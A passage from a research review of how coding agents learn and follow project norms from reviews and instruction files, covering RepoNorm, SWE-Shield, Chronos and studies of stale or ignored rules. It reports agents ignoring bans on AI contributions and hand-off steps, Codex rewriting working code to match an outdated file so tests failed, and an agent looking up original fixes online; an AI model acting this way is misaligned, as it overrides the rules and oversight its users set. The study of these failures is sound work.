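It also avoids counting the same evidence twice. For example, the `min` and `max` filters share a helper function, so their agreement isn't independent support. A review comment like "use our retry helper here" would need this kind of checking before it became a rule for the whole codebase.

RepoNorm then accepts the norm, rejects it or holds it for review. It checks the project's change history if a particular question is still unanswered. The coding agent receives only the accepted norms, arranged by file path, and chooses which to read.

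He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks in six small Python projects. They listed 160 reference norms for these tasks and wrote automated checks for them. Each cell below gives the result without RepoNorm, then with it.

| Model | Compliance with all norms | Compliance with contribution requirements | Passed all functional tests | Passed functional tests and norm checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
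| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66% → 73% | 34% → 49% | 60% → 69% | 4 → 10 tasks |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 64% → 69% | 32% → 43% | 45% → 52% | 3 → 6 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% → 63% | 25% → 33% | 31% → 36% | 1 → 2 tasks |

RepoNorm raised overall compliance by 5–7 percentage points (7–11% in relative terms). Compliance rose more, by 8–15 points (32–45%), for contribution requirements, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, code comments, style and type annotations. RepoNorm made little difference to compliance with norms on how the code should behave, because agents already followed about 88–96% of them. The gains in functional tests could be due to chance.

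He and colleagues also gave the agents general documentation generated by another system, CodeWiki, and overall compliance hardly changed. So the improvement in compliance doesn't come merely from having more to read about the project.

Even with RepoNorm, the best model fully satisfied both sets of checks on only 10 of 121 tasks. One reason is that the accepted norms fully covered 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly covered another 28. In a sample of accepted norms, 86% were correct in every detail. When another model reviewed the undecided norms and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 84 of 160, but the share correct in every detail fell to 75%. He and colleagues didn't test whether coding agents do better with this larger, less accurate set.

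All three coding models are small and inexpensive, and a stronger agent may read the contribution guide without prompting. The documentation checks are lenient, because they detect whether the agent changed the right document but not whether the new text is accurate. The compliance gains remained when He and colleagues left those checks out. Coding with RepoNorm used about a third more tokens than coding without it.

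### What review comments could add

Neither *Learning to Commit* nor RepoNorm learns from review comments. An accepted diff shows the code a project ended up with, and existing code shows what programmers usually do, but a reviewer can use a comment to explain why programmers do it or which alternative they rejected.

This would help when a project is changing its standards. If forty hand-written retry loops remain in the code, RepoNorm's search would find forty counterexamples to a rule requiring the helper. Copilot's memory has the same problem when it checks a stored fact against the code. A single comment such as "we're replacing these as we touch them" would explain why the old loops aren't exceptions to the standard.

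A case from Django, a framework for building websites, shows the value of knowing which alternatives developers rejected. Developers fixed a problem with duplicate database results by calling `distinct()`, then reverted the fix because it failed with one kind of database. Years later, reviewers discussed three options and chose `Exists()` instead. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same problem to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. It chose `distinct()` and passed all the tests. The final code shows that `Exists()` works, but an agent would have to read the discussion or the record of the revert to learn why developers rejected `distinct()`.

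Yu and colleagues built SWE-Shield, the closest test so far of whether review comments help agents write code. A model extracts suggestions and their reasons from old review threads, then checks whether later commits adopted them. It also keeps suggestions that nobody adopted, since they may show a trade-off. It then groups related suggestions into "design constraints" that each describe a problem, the possible solutions and when each solution applies. Two experienced developers examined 374 of them and judged 90% valid.

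Agents often wrote patches that passed the tests but broke the constraints. Across seven combinations of agent and model, at most half of the patches satisfied every applicable constraint. Passing the tests had almost no statistical relationship with satisfying the constraints.

Yu and colleagues then gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches that broke at least one constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and all except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. In one case the agent recognised that it should reuse existing code but still wrote its own version as a fallback.

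The experiment shows that agents can make some use of the standards in review comments when they are given the right ones. It doesn't show how well they would do with a project's earlier reviews, because some of the constraints come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, which an agent working on the issue for the first time couldn't have read. Yu and colleagues also compared the revised patches with first drafts, not with drafts that agents revised without the constraints, so revision alone might have fixed some of the violations.

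*Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Chronos, a system that also uses review discussions. Chronos condenses each merged pull request's description, discussion and code into a card that records why the change was needed, how the developers made it and what could go wrong. It links the cards through shared files, references and other connections, so an agent can find related changes even if their descriptions use different words.

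Across six models, the full Chronos system raised the average share of benchmark tasks solved from 69.2% to 72.9%. Some of the gain may come from producing two patches for each task and choosing between them. For one model, Yin and colleagues tested single-patch versions, which solved 77.8% and 78.4% of tasks, compared with 76.4% without Chronos. The score is based on functional tests, so it doesn't measure whether the code followed the project's standards. It also doesn't separate the value of the discussions from that of the old code.

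No published study appears to have compared review comments with a project's documents, code and accepted changes as material for teaching a coding agent. Researchers could do this by preparing two guides for the same project from records before a fixed date, one based on those three sources and the other on the same sources plus the project's review threads. The guides should be equally long, so that a difference in length doesn't affect the results. The same agent would then attempt tasks from after that date with each guide, and the project's reviewers would mark the changes they wanted without knowing which guide the agent had used. If the review threads contain standards that the other sources lack, the reviewers should ask for fewer changes when the agent has the second guide.

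To test learning from one named reviewer, researchers could combine this experiment with the swapped-history test and have the reviewer judge the patches blind. The systems described here aren't designed to learn one reviewer's standards. The Microsoft rules and RepoNorm's norms apply to everyone's code, and Chronos removes people's names from its cards.

Either version would have to keep the agent from looking up the answers. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent with unrestricted web access solved 93% of a set of public programming tasks, often by finding the original fixes online. When Chen and colleagues blocked search engines and code-hosting sites and told the agent not to look for solutions, it solved 73%.

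## Whether agents follow stored rules and whether the rules stay true

A standard inferred correctly from old reviews is useful only if the agent follows it, and it becomes harmful if the agent keeps following it after the project has changed. Researchers studied both problems in 2026, mostly using instruction files.

### Following a rule and completing the task

Many of these studies measure whether agents solve more tasks with an instruction file, which is different from whether they follow it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured both in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). They built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and added 300 tasks from popular projects without such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task both without a file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks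 with the developers' own files.

Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could be due to chance (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The generated files increased costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files, though. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap comes from differences between the projects, since a project whose file mentions uv probably depends on it. But the agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools when they had a file.

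*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no measurable change in correctness across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Neither result is a reason to stop recording review standards, since tests seldom check whether code meets them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that the content of rules hardly matters. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and tested rules on 58 bug-fixing tasks that Claude Code solved only some of the time. Finding the tasks and testing the rules took more than 5,000 runs. Claude Code solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either expert-curated rules or randomly chosen rule files.

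The 50.0% comes from a single attempt at each task. In Zhang and colleagues' next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three attempts. Two of the seven rule sets in the first experiment did better than that, one did the same and four did worse, so it isn't clear that the rules helped.

They also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and tested the effect on 35 tasks. Performance fell by more than five points when they removed any of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four positive directives, such as following the existing code style. But a change of that size can reflect a difference of only two tasks, and the pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points.

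This evidence isn't a good reason for a team to delete its style rules. The score counted only passing tests, so it couldn't show an improvement in style. Zhang and colleagues also focused on general advice and set aside project-specific rules, which made up 65% of the rules they had collected. Project-specific rules are the kind a team would learn from its reviews.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code follows stored instructions by using a rule that no agent would follow by chance. Claude Code had to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. It did so in 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons, and in none of the 1,669 functions written without the instruction. Compliance didn't detectably change when McMillan lengthened the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule, added more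 instruction files or put a contradictory rule in a second file.

The task made a larger difference. Claude Code complied in 71% of functions when building a new dashboard page but only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, so something else about that task could explain the gap. The low figure is still a concern because much of what teams review is changes to existing code.

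Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each further function lowering the odds by 5.6% on average. Suppose the chance of compliance starts at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Ten functions later, the odds would be

```
(7/3) × 0.944^10 ≈ 1.31
```

or a chance of about 57%. The real decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. But a team that checks only the first few functions an agent writes may overestimate how well it follows the rules.

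### Rules an agent must find and rules that tell it to stop

The instruction files in those experiments load automatically or go straight into the prompt, but agents seldom look for rules kept elsewhere. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) had four agents work on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that regulate AI contributions. When the relevant rule wasn't in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

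The table gives the range across the four agents. The last column covers only runs that broke the rule and shows how many the agent corrected after one message naming the violation.

| Rule | Followed unaided | Followed when quoted in AGENTS.md | Corrected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI assistance | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
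| Don't submit AI contributions | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule increased disclosure for three of the four agents but hardly affected whether they ran the checks. Feedback worked much better for both rules. The agents rarely withdrew a contribution even after a message quoting the ban, perhaps because the user had asked them to fix the issue. The figures for leaving a step to a person are rough because each agent had only nine or ten runs.

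A rule such as "use our retry helper" changes how the agent does its work, so it is closer to the first two rows. On this evidence, a team shouldn't rely on an instruction file to enforce rules that require the agent to stop, like "don't change the card-charging code without asking the payments team".

### A rule that a library upgrade makes wrong

Suppose the comment about the retry helper became this rule in March: "In the orders service, wrap every request to another system in `with_retries`." The network library made one attempt per request at the time, and the helper called it up to three times. In September, the team upgrades to a version of the library that makes up to three attempts by itself. The line below hasn't changed, but its effect has:

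```python
# March: up to 3 attempts. September: up to 3 × 3 = 9 attempts.
with_retries(lambda: http.get(url, timeout=5), attempts=3)
```

If the billing system is down and each attempt takes the full five seconds, the customer now waits 45 seconds instead of 15. The billing system also receives three times as many requests during the outage. The team removes the helper from its existing calls but forgets about the rule.

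A coding agent then follows the rule when it writes a function to fetch refunds. The tests pass because the test server answers the first request. A program that searches instruction files for references to deleted code wouldn't find the mistake either, because other services still use `with_retries`.

Agents follow outdated rules. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the conventions in the code, for example by requiring `print` where the code used logging. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. Without further guidance, 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file and only 4.2% matched the code.

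Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive information. The instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in a web page can't redirect an agent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the rule or the code reached the model, so it can't confirm it.

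The proposed remedy is a sentence in the user's own instruction file that tells agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it, and to report the conflict. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices matched the code and every run passed its tests. But the documentation was wrong in all 40 projects, so the results don't show how agents would do when the code is wrong instead.

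In the retry example, the sentence would help if the team had removed the helper from its old calls. If the team had upgraded the library but left those calls alone, the code and the rule would agree, and both would be out of date. The sentence could also do harm during a migration, when most existing code still follows the old convention.

### Why old rules accumulate

Teams add rules much more readily than they remove them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over its lifetime. Wholesale rewrites accounted for about two-thirds of the instructions removed, and the files typically grew again afterward.

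Outside these rewrites, maintainers were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. If they were mainly clearing out rules that had gone out of date, the opposite would be expected. Chakrabarti argues that people forget why a rule exists and then can't safely remove it. In this model, the chance of deleting a rule that is *a* commits old is roughly

```
h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) · s(a)
```

Here e^(−ba) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the rule, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. The estimate for b is 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222). Because deletion becomes rare so quickly, the model predicts that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually.

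Chakrabarti didn't measure what maintainers remembered. Maintainers would also delete older rules less often if they had removed the bad ones early and kept the good ones. Chakrabarti tested one version of this explanation and found that it fitted the data worse, but other versions remain possible. A rule's age also doesn't show that it is wrong.

Some rules may become unnecessary as models improve. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 agent failures in a personal repository of notes and scripts, mostly over six weeks. He later replayed five of them with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the original failure did not occur even without the fix.

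Only one of those three cases tested the agent without a written rule. The rule was to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and the agent made no mistakes in three runs without it. Three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, because an agent that fails that often would still have about a 5% chance of three clean runs (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The title's claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis but is not yet established.

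In all three runs of the fourth case without the fix, the agent added a skill but left outdated skill counts elsewhere in the documentation. Better models may make some rules about careless behaviour redundant, but a library upgrade can still make a rule false. A false rule is more serious, because a redundant one mostly wastes space in the prompt.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried limiting the length of the main rule file. That file shrank, but rules moved into other files, and the total rule text grew from about 4,900 words to 15,100 over the six weeks.

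### Who reviews changes to the rules

Reviewers could catch an outdated or mistaken rule when someone edits the instruction file, but they often don't comment on those edits. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in popular repositories. Only 792 (27.6%) received a substantive comment on the instructions.

The true share with a substantive comment may be even lower, because the sample excluded pull requests on which only the author or nobody had commented. Reviewers may have read the instructions without commenting, but they often had other changes to review. In 69% of the pull requests, the author had also changed other files, and in 33%, the reviewers commented only on other parts of the change.

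Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers would raise the same 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about instruction files. They could test 1,912 of them. Codex matched 1.3%, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, 3.9%. The three together matched 6.9%. The table shows how many concerns each tool matched in six of the 16 categories.

| Human reviewer's concern | Total | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
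|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The rule is trivial | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The content is outdated | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This scoring has the usual problem with held-out comments, but where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed. In one case, a human reviewer noticed that the instructions referred to a directory that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the folder structure.

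AI does better when asked to search for outdated statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a monthly audit on 47 known cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half in each run, with few false alarms. The test was somewhat easy, because an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47. Nine runs on three models together found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that couldn't be detected without the project's history. The retry rule would probably be hard to find too, because the auditor would have to know what the library upgrade had changed.

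Weak review is a bigger problem when a tool generates the rules. Someone who writes a rule by hand usually knows what prompted it, whereas a model may add conditions that no reviewer asked for, as Kleene did. If the tool keeps its rules in a vendor's dashboard, they may never appear in a pull request.

Agents that follow a mistaken rule will also write more code that complies with it, and a system such as RepoNorm, which tests norms against existing code, may then count that code as evidence for the rule.

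### What the remedies can fix

Automated checks have the best evidence for getting agents to follow stored rules. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into Python checks that run while the agent works. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites it as raising compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own replay, outdated counts remained in all three runs without a check and in neither of the two completed runs with one, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

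A check enforces a rule even when the rule is out of date. *ContextCov* updates its checks when the instruction file changes, but in the retry example nobody changed the file, so a check that required `with_retries` would reject correct code after the upgrade. A developer would see the rejection and could question it, but an agent following the written rule might add the extra retries without anyone noticing.

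Linking a rule to its source, as Qodo and the Microsoft team do, helps people judge whether the rule still applies, as long as the source gives the reason for it. The comment "use our retry helper here" doesn't mention that the library made only one attempt, so someone who followed a link to the comment couldn't tell from it that the upgrade had removed the need for the rule.

Chakrabarti had a model maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds, with and without notes on why it had added each one. The model was trying to satisfy hidden requirements, such as a certain number of paragraphs. It ended with 211.3% more instructions than the reference set without notes and 1.4% more with them, but satisfied 44.0% of the requirements either way. The requirements never changed, so the experiment tested whether notes help remove surplus rules, but not whether they help remove rules that have become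 false.

The benefit was smaller on real instruction files. Chakrabarti had a model prune files from 11 test cases, with or without reasons reconstructed from the project's history. Agents satisfied 42.1% of the instructions tested with the original files, 37.6% after pruning without reasons, and 44.2% after pruning with them. The reasons mainly seem to have prevented harmful deletions. The relative gain over the original files is only about 5%, while the paper's headline improvement of 17.7% uses a different baseline.

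None of these studies tested expiry dates. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and setting a date to retest the rule. Retesting needn't take long or cost much, since the 30 replay runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But rerunning the task shows whether the agent still needs the rule, not whether the rule is still true. A one-year expiry date would also leave the retry rule in force for six months after the upgrade.

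Deleting unused rules, as Copilot's memory does, wouldn't remove the retry rule while agents keep applying it, and it could remove good rules that seldom apply. It would be better to review a rule when the condition that makes it true may have changed. The team could record that the retry rule assumes a library that makes only one attempt, and an automated check could flag the rule for review whenever the library's version changes. This is untested, but it would have flagged the rule on the day of the upgrade.

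A person who approves a new rule can only check that it is right at the time. The retry rule was right in March, so a careful approver would have accepted it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi personally approved every rule change, and the documentation still went out of date. None of these studies compares approved rules with unapproved ones. The lack of comments on instruction files also suggests that many approvals involve little scrutiny.

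Approval can still stop a rule that was wrong from the start, or one that half the team disagrees with. The approver can also ask the reviewer why the rule is needed and record the answer while people still remember it. Bugbot's automatic disabling is a weaker safeguard than approval because it depends on developers objecting, and nobody objects when an agent follows a bad rule unnoticed.
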